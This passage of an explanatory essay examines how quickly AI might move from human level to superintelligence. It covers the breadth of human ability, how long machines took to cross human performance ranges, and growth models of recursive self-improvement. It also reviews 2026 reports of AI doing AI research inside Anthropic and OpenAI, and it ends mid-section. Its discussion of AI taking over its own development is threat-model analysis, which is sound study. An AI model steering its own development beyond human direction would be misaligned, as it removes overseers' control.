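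The order of the two rows labelled "superintelligence" is debatable. Genewein and colleagues imagine a group that coordinates ideally but has only old technology. Real organisations rarely coordinate that well, but they can use modern tools, including other AI systems. A system that reliably beat the experts of 2010 might therefore still face serious competition from a modern company.

Newman expects the intermediate stage to last for years, if not decades. He argues that skill compounds in complex work. If a weaker programmer plans twice as many steps and takes twice as long over each, the project takes four times as long. A modest improvement in ability can therefore turn a task from impossible to easy within one generation of models. But tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so AI would master them one after another. Greater intelligence also doesn't help much where people are waiting for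 hardware or experimental results. Newman's remarks on what AI could not do are now out of date, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

Today's systems have not reached even the first row of the table. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI, even at the level of the median person. The 2026 results on office work and research judgement support this view.

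The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes closest to meeting the higher standards, because on this one problem it surpassed what an entire field had achieved in far more than ten years. But Alpöge and Claude produced it together, and a superintelligence would have to do as well by itself on almost every other kind of problem.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

An AI system that thought as well as a human expert would still differ from one in several useful ways. Genewein and colleagues attribute these differences to AI consisting of code and data, which any sufficiently powerful computer can run.

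The most obvious advantage is speed. Current language models can read several books in seconds. Faster chips speed up each step of reasoning, and more chips let a system explore many lines of thought in parallel.

Developers can also copy a system exactly, including everything it has learned. They can stop a copy, store it and restart it later, or move it to a better computer. Making another copy of an AI specialist requires only available hardware, not the years it takes to train another human specialist. Newman adds that a team of AIs would never have to wait for the one member who understood some part of a project, because its managers could copy that member.

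Engineers can also expand a computer's working memory and increase the speed at which it reads and writes, whereas the brain tightly limits how much a person can keep in mind at once.

Copies can also share experience. A developer can record what one copy saw and did, and train the others on the recording. Identical networks can even exchange the weight adjustments each has calculated from its own experience. Learning from recordings is limited, however, because a record of another agent's decisions does not always show what would have happened if that agent had acted differently.

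Today's models have these advantages to very different degrees. Speed and copying already work on a large scale. Sharing experience is much less developed, because copies with fixed weights can pass on written notes but not lasting skills.

Digital systems also have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy. They also discuss N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and communicate so little information. A machine that communicates at enormous speed may not need such models and so may never develop them. Training on human writing seems to give AI many human abstractions, but it is unclear whether this is enough.

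### A hundred thousand expert-years in one year

Suppose a developer runs 2,000 copies of a system, each as good as one human expert but 50 times faster. In one year they do as much work as 2,000 × 50 = 100,000 experts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same number in a scenario where AI research starts with an effective population of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers.

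Ten thousand experts working for ten years also supply 100,000 expert-years, so the 2,000 copies would match the low end of the standard set by Genewein and colleagues in a tenth of the time. To match 30,000 experts that quickly, the developer would need 6,000 copies. It might soon be able to afford them, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the budget for 2,000 copies would pay for 32,000 two years later.

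Equal quantity would not be enough, however, because the standard requires the system to win on virtually all tasks. Two thousand copies of a brilliant number theorist would be little help in designing a vaccine. Each copy would have to match an expert in whatever field the problem required, which is much harder than matching one human expert. Even then, the calculation assumes that copies can divide the work as well as people do, which is uncertain.

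Thinking faster also doesn't speed up every kind of work. In a ten-year project, for example, 10,000 experts might spend nine years thinking and one year waiting for experiments. The copies could do the 90,000 expert-years of thinking in 0.9 years. If the experiments still took a year and could not overlap with the thinking, the project would take 1.9 years, nearly twice the time allowed. Adding more copies would shorten only the thinking. To meet the time limit, the copies would need better ideas that let them do fewer experiments.

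Newman raises a similar doubt about a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein. Together they would achieve more than one Einstein could, but at some point many of them would be doing routine work or waiting for results.

The comparison also favours the AI in one way, because the imaginary experts have only the knowledge of 2010, while the AI can use everything discovered since. It could win on some problems because it already knew an answer that people found after 2010. A fair test would have to exclude such problems.

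On a purely theoretical problem that can easily be split into parts, 100,000 expert-years of work in one year would come close to the standard. In biology or engineering, the same amount of work could fall far short. Genewein and colleagues do, however, find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence. That workforce would be vastly larger than the one in this example, and they give no exact number at which it would become superintelligent.

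### The distance between an ordinary person and Einstein

The time between human-level AI and superintelligence also depends on how hard it is to build a mind somewhat better than an ordinary person's. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky criticises the habit of picturing intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He draws a longer line that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, places the two humans almost side by side, and continues far beyond them.

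Yudkowsky's reason is that all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein and the least gifted adult both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's genes can have differed only slightly from other people's. Yudkowsky also argues that evolution did not shape this design for science. People have to concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, so the best human is unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible.

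Others have concluded that if the range of human intelligence is narrow, a developer whose AI reaches the lower end should have AI at the upper end soon afterwards. The forum discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains that this matters for safety because the width of the range affects how much time people have between AI that is economically important and AI that could threaten human survival.

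There is good evidence of a lot of room above human level, at least in arithmetic and chess. The claim about speed is much weaker. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that nearly identical designs can perform very differently. For example, runners have similar bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations could also cause much of the variation between people. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't show the machine was easy to improve.

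AI Impacts, a research group, also collected evidence that the human range is wide in practice. In one study of scientific laboratories, the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest, about a third of participants scored zero and one scored 100.

A commenter on *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* defends the narrow view by arguing that human abilities often vary by only a factor of two or three on scales with a true zero. But if Newman is right that skill compounds, a twofold advantage at each of three levels of a project would produce an eightfold difference in the result. People may therefore differ little in basic mental capacity but widely in what they accomplish.

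### How long machines took to cross the human range

More direct evidence comes from AI Impacts, which estimated how long machines took to pass through the range of human performance in several tasks.

| Task | From first attempt to beginner | From beginner to top human level | Reached top human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | 2006 |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years | 1994 |
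| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | 2017 |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years | 2018 |
| ImageNet (naming objects in photographs) | over 14 years | 3 years | 2015 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) traces progress from a 1957 program with an Elo rating of about 800, the level of a beginner, to Rybka 1.2, whose rating of 2902 exceeded the highest any human has achieved. The 1957 rating is poorly sourced. By 2020 the best program had reached 3558. These figures imply that programs gained about 43 points a year within the human range and 47 a year above it, so progress neither stalled nor suddenly jumped at human level.

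The estimate for draughts is less exact. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956 probably played at beginner level or better. The program Chinook won the title in 1994 because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew due to illness after six drawn games.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that Go programs were already better than beginners by 1987. AlphaGo defeated the world's top-ranked player 30 years later. The blog essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) shows that how fast progress appears depends on the starting point. Go programs took 20 years to rise from below the level of children to world champion, but only six months to go from their first win against a professional to beating Lee Sedol, so progress would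 have looked sudden to someone who watched only professional games.

ImageNet is the best example of AI rapidly crossing the human performance range, but its human standard is weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner level on five people, whose median accuracy was 81%, and its upper level on one practised person, whose error rate was 5.1%. A neural network reached an error rate of 4.5% in 2015. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* objects that many of the human errors were over fine distinctions, such as dog breeds. It cites a later study that accepted several labels for a picture and separated living things from objects. The median human in that study was right 99% of the time, and the best model 95%.

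The games and the image test probably differ because nearly everyone can recognise everyday objects, whereas beginners play chess very badly. A machine that matches an untrained person has little of the human range left to cross in recognising objects, but much more in skills that take years of study. Yudkowsky's picture may therefore fit some abilities better than others.

Language models have crossed parts of the range much faster than game programs did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models repeatedly went from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. In late 2023, for example, the best model scored 39% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which specialists scored 65%. Models overtook the specialists about a year later.

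Such figures cover only the upper part of the range, and researchers tend to build benchmarks that models might soon master. Progress near expert level was much slower on one medical task. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs for diagnosing this eye disease started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it.

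General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed groups of people on a scale closely related to Epoch's index, using mainly technical and scientific benchmarks. It found that AI passed average people in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and specialists in May 2025. It projected that AI would pass top performers around October 2027.

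On this scale, top performers are as far above specialists as specialists are above average people. This suggests that the range of human ability is not narrow, but the measurement is fragile. The level for top performers depends on only two scores, one from a geography benchmark and one from an olympiad medallist who solved competition problems. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5. Newer models have solved research-level mathematics problems, so AI may already be ahead of the projection in that field.

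The Lab also removed eight of 38 benchmarks, including tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, average people ranked above the specialists, because most of the scores for average people came from tests that were unusually hard for AI. The dates therefore apply to technical questions, not general intelligence.

The historical evidence refutes the idea that machines always pass quickly from ordinary to exceptional human performance, but not Yudkowsky's claim about general intelligence. Chess programs did not have general intelligence, and he could say that the language models of 2022 did not have an ordinary person's general intelligence either, and that the crossing he has in mind had therefore not begun. This reply is reasonable, but it makes his claim impossible to test until somebody builds a system that clearly has such intelligence. AI Impacts adds that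 past crossing times would be a poorer guide if AI began to improve itself.

### Why there may be no single moment of crossing

Even in chess, the date when AI surpassed humans could be 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, or 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the best human rating. Korzekwa (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that the comparison in that game depends on how fast the AI may give commands. Margondai and colleagues describe a research-engineering test of 2024-generation models in which AI scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the AI with 32 hours.

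A crossing is even harder to define for work without a score. *Superhuman isn't well specified* argues that the word "superhuman" works for chess but not for persuasion or a remote office job, which requires many skills that are hard to measure. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to measure more crossing times but, mostly for practical reasons, became a comparison of the strengths and errors of people and programs.

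Placing systems on a single scale of intelligence also hides how different these strengths are. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that such a scale ranks narrow AI below people, even when the AI outperforms them at its own task, because people can do so many other things. Burnell and colleagues mention abilities that people lack, such as perceiving distance with laser sensors. They also argue that a system that lags behind people in just one of the ten faculties they list does not match the generality of human intelligence.

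Success in one domain can therefore be a poor guide to success in another. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, persisting with a bad strategy in a chess endgame even though it had tools and feedback. A person who programmed as well would probably have noticed the problem and tried something else. The paper accepts that a later model may fix this failure, but argues more broadly that people are badly wrong to expect AI abilities to go together as they do in humans. The gap is even larger in physical work. According to Margondai and colleagues, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

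If AI surpasses humans in one field, that is some evidence that it will in others, since benchmark scores tend to rise together. A breakthrough in mathematics is a good reason to expect progress in programming, but a much weaker reason to expect it in management or politics.

Because AI's abilities are uneven, the date of superintelligence also depends on how many domains AI must lead in to qualify. Suppose that AI overtakes the best humans in ten domains, one each year from 2024 to 2033. It would lead in five by 2028 but in nine only by 2032. Requiring superiority in "virtually all domains" is like requiring nine of the ten, so the date depends on the domains where AI overtakes humans last.

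The final stage could nevertheless be short. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. If its last serious weakness were lasting memory, for example, solving that problem would add memory to abilities already far beyond any person's. Uneven abilities could therefore lead to a long period of moderate capability that ends quickly. The quick end would come only if the weak abilities kept improving after they reached human level. If an AI's judgement stopped at the level of an ordinary manager, its superhuman mathematics would not make it better than the best humans at running a company.

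## Could AI that does AI research bring superintelligence quickly?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that this machine could design a better one, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that the argument depends on this step repeating, with each system better than the last at building its successor.

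Good's machine was already superintelligent by most definitions, so his argument doesn't explain how anyone would build it. Current versions of the argument start earlier, with AI that is good at AI research. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. This loop could end the period of moderate capability within a few years if it is strong, but a weak loop would speed up progress only for a while.

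### How the loop would work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing the training, and research, which involves deciding what to try. In a typical round of improvement, a researcher thinks of a change to the training method, and someone codes the change and tests it in a small experiment. If it helps, the team tries it on a larger scale and then includes it in the next main training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. AI can take over these steps one at a time, and each new model can do more of them or do them better.

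Better AI could also design better chips, but building and equipping chip factories takes years. A developer can use improved software almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on an explosion driven by software alone, which would compress years of progress into months or less. Chan and Winter's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

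Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Frontier developers now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models, which might not be true of the first such systems.

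### The condition for acceleration

A workforce of millions of AIs would not necessarily produce an intelligence explosion, because discoveries usually get harder to make. In farming, drug development and computer chips, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. The outcome depends on whether AI labour would grow fast enough to make up for this.

Let $A$ be the level of the software, measured by its efficiency. If $A$ doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers. Most analyses use a formula that the economist Charles Jones developed for the growth of technology:

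$$g = \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of $A$, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if $\lambda$ is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

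With a fixed number of human researchers, $L$ is constant and growth slows down as $A$ rises. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, $L$ is proportional to $A$, and the formula becomes:

$$g = k'A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth now speeds up as the software improves if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which researchers usually write as $r = \lambda/\beta > 1$. If $r$ is 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If $r$ is less than 1, AI still contributes to the research, but each doubling of the software takes longer than the one before.

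Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the previous. Suppose, as an illustration, that $\beta$ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes four months.

| $r$ | $\lambda$ | Each doubling compared with the previous one | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 7% shorter | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | the same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 7% longer | 7.5 months | 56 months |

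Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even with $r$ at 0.8, this takes less than five years. Progress speeds up when $r$ is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, but it can be fast or slow in either case. Over the first few doublings, the starting speed matters more than $r$.

### Estimates of the return to research

In principle, researchers can estimate $r$ from historical data. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried two ways of measuring research effort.

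One approach was to count published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing. Chan and colleagues report that this gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the 90% interval for language models, about 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, are compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown because they include values above and below 1.

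Ho and Whitfill's other method used data on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff numbers grew at a continuous annual rate of about 0.85, computing power at 1.3 and software efficiency at 1.1. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the research effort, as they estimate from its share of spending, the combined effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an $r$ of roughly 0.96, just below the threshold.

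In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a value of exactly 1. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, although they don't know how developers divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

These figures could be too high or too low. Counts of language papers or OpenAI employees leave out the ideas that language models take from computer vision and from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise $r$. But computing power grew very fast during the same years, and some methods help much more at large scale. Some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, in which case $r$ would be lower on fixed hardware.

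Chan and colleagues calculate what the paper-count estimates would imply if nothing else held progress back. They average the three fields to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the previous one. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

This result depends on more than $r$. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of discovery. But Ord describes the Jones model as limiting $\lambda$ to 1 or less, because researchers get in each other's way. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were both half as large, $r$ would be the same, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17.

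Another problem is that the model describes a growing number of researchers rather than more intelligent ones. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Greater intelligence could strengthen the loop, since many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. But intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency, which would weaken the loop.

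From the numbers alone, I can be fairly confident only that acceleration is plausible, not that it is likely.

### How short can each round become?

With $r$ at 1.2 in the illustration, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 60 months. Nobody expects infinite progress, so the model must stop matching reality before then. Ord examines one reason, which is that improvement comes in separate rounds, because a new AI model has to exist before it can help build the next one.

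He calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that capability cannot become infinite by any fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the rounds last one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total never exceeds two years, but if they last one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit. Making each improvement larger cannot compensate for rounds that stay the same length.

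Training runs for frontier models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each round of improvement needed a run that long, there would be at most four rounds a year. Ord's result rules out infinite growth but still allows very fast growth. If each round made the software four times as good, four rounds would make it 256 times as good. Some rounds are also much shorter than a full training run, because developers can give an existing model extra training or improve its harness. It is unclear how much they could gain this way before they needed a new model.

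### Computing power for experiments

AI systems doing research would need computing power to test their ideas as well as to come up with them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI labour grew a thousandfold while the hardware stayed the same, most of the new AI researchers would be waiting to run their experiments.

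In Ho and Whitfill's example, computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and stays fixed. Extra labour then affects only the remaining third, so $r$ must be divided by three. This lowers the highest central estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6, so all the central estimates are below 1.

Other formulas set an absolute limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses one in which labour and computing power can only partly replace each other. With equal weights, it has this form:

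$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$F$ is the research effort, $K$ is the computing power for experiments, and both $L$ and $K$ equal 1 today. With $\rho = -0.2$, a thousand times as much labour increases research effort about tenfold. Even unlimited labour can't increase it by more than a factor of $2^5 = 32$, which agrees with the essay's figure of about 30. This limit is still high, since at 30 times today's pace, ten years of software progress would take four months.

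How much this constraint slows progress depends on whether small experiments are informative. If researchers can test an idea on a tiny model and predict how it will work on a large one, they can do a lot with fixed hardware. They already make some such predictions. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but this doesn't help if the experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models.

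Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Such an experiment would be more convincing than another estimate from paper counts, though only a few companies could run it at the scale of a frontier model.

Fixed hardware also removes a source of progress that developers rely on today. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If so, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its current pace. In practice, developers keep buying hardware, partly with money that better AI earns them, so hardware limits would slow progress less than they do in these models.

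### Knowing what counts as an improvement

An automated researcher also needs a reliable way to tell whether a change has made the model better. AI research has an advantage here, because an agent can often make a change, test it and see the result within hours. But good judgement is much harder to test than programming speed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it and could have missed a change. Still, the pattern is consistent with progress being fastest where success is easy to measure.

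Cunningham and colleagues explain how this could lead to a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each of which uses half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that part to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other part. Some software can also be improved only so much. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get only twice as fast.

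Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning lets models produce their own training data, but this again works best where success is easy to check. In biology, for example, a model might have to wait for a laboratory experiment.

The reply is that improvements in a narrow field can have wide effects. An AI that only tries to raise benchmark scores might discover a better learning algorithm, which would also help with tasks that no benchmark covers. Cunningham and colleagues accept this possibility, but no one has a good estimate of how likely it is.

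### The steps left to people

When AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the total gain. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole runs faster by this factor:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If 80% of the work ran 10 times faster, the whole would run $1/(0.2 + 0.08)$, or about 3.6, times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the whole would run only five times faster, because the other 20% would still take people as long as before.

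The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the people reviewing it became the bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

But the law assumes that the human share stays fixed. Anthropic could let another AI review the code, and then the bottleneck would move elsewhere. If AI did 99% of the work at 10 times the speed, the overall speedup would rise from 3.6 times to about 9 times. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Deciding what to work on is an obvious candidate, since the results of those decisions can take months to appear.

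### What AI did inside the companies in 2026

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Its broader index covers research and development as a whole. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of this work that Claude completed by itself, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's term for this is work that Claude "leads", and it used its own models to make the ratings.

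Claude's share of the work rose very quickly, from 1% to 26% in five months, but that share doesn't measure how much research sped up. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, the work overall would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mainly took on tasks that were never holding up progress.

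On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds a full workday to the total.

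OpenAI's data on supervision are more informative. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning accounted for a tiny fraction of the agents' output. Researchers ran more experiments, but OpenAI also had much more computing power, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. Fewer researchers asked colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. This drop in requests for help is modest evidence, but it concerns a real obstacle to research rather than the amount of code.

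AI also seems to be getting better at choosing what to do next in research. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. However, choosing the next step is only a small part of directing a project.

AI attempts at whole research projects have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. Reviewers accepted the paper for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a less encouraging study, Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026). Trehan and Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses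 both in judging what was worth pursuing and in carrying it out. Newer models have come out since, but Chan and colleagues note that even GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Ramez Naam's analysis of OpenAI's internal tasks found slower growth than benchmarks had suggested, which is another reason for caution. If agents improve faster on benchmarks than on the research their developers need, benchmark trends will overstate how much AI can speed up its own development.

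### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past data suggest that the index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows by a factor of 2.7.

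Suppose a model one point higher on the index makes research more productive by a fraction $x$. With $r$ equal to 1, software efficiency eventually rises by about the same fraction, which adds roughly $6.5x$ points to the index. The loop sustains itself if this gain exceeds the original one point, so $x$ must be greater than $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The real figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because human labour is only one part of research.

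The gap between 9% and 15% makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. If $r$ were 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8%. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain over those last four would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

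Researchers also disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour accounts for a third of research effort, so labour would have to increase eightfold to double the total, which falls between the other two figures. A real fourfold gain would therefore already have a large effect, though Redwood Research's title suggests doubt that the gain was real.

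Benchmark trends can show that progress has sped up without showing why. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's analysis of the capability index around the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth nearly doubled, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year; if it changed with Claude Opus 4.6, growth more than quadrupled, from 15.7 to 67.4. The second result depends heavily on a single model released two months after Opus 4.6.

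Later scores suggest that the faster rate did not last. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Anthropic's chart. From there, the best score would have reached about 189 by September at 67 points a year, or about 173 at 29 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch's index that month. The two scales may not match exactly, but the scores look more like one unusually large jump than a lasting acceleration. However, METR's November report that AI may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic is more recent than any of these estimates.

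Chan and colleagues also conclude that the productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Some forecasters are more confident. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### From faster AI research to superintelligence

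According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic considers three futures possible: progress stalls, AI keeps making research more productive while people choose the direction, or AI takes over its own development completely. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no sign that progress is levelling off. The lack of such a sign is weak evidence against a later stall, since growth can look exponential for a long time before it levels off.

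Even fully automating AI research would not immediately produce what most definitions call superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter for the wider economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to improve itself, so it could rapidly get better at programming, mathematics and AI research while its management or medical judgement improved much more slowly. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

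A narrow acceleration could still bring superintelligence much closer. Millions of automated researchers could work directly on the abilities that models lack, and software a thousand times as efficient would let developers run far more copies on the same hardware. The most important discovery might be a way for models to learn lasting skills from little experience. Models could then improve at a job by doing it, even where nobody had written a good test. Without such a discovery, AI could become extraordinarily good at improving AI and still depend on people and slow experiments for much of what superintelligence requires.

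## Can more computing power, new learning methods or many copies lead to superintelligence?

AI could also become superintelligent even if people still do most AI research. Developers could give current methods far more computing power, or find new methods that let models learn from experience. They could also run so many copies of a capable system that the group outperforms any human organisation. Companies are trying all three approaches at once, and success with one would make the others easier.

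### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, by combining three trends:

- The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades.
- Spending on computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the last decade.
- Algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient each year. For example, the computation it takes to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen at about this rate.

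Cheaper hardware and higher spending together multiply computing power by 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 a year, close to the fourfold annual growth in the computing power of the largest training runs. Better algorithms multiply this by another 3, giving 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten. The table shows how the result changes if some trends speed up or stop.

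| Assumption | Growth per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| All trends continue, and algorithms improve 6 times a year | 22.5 times | 2.2 years |
| All trends continue | 11.25 times | 2.9 years |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | 4.6 years |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 times | 17 years |

The factor for algorithms is especially uncertain, and the figure of 6 comes from a newer estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. The trends also depend on each other, because developers find many improvements to algorithms by running large experiments. If spending stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, and 4.6 years would be too short.

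### What the extra computing power buys

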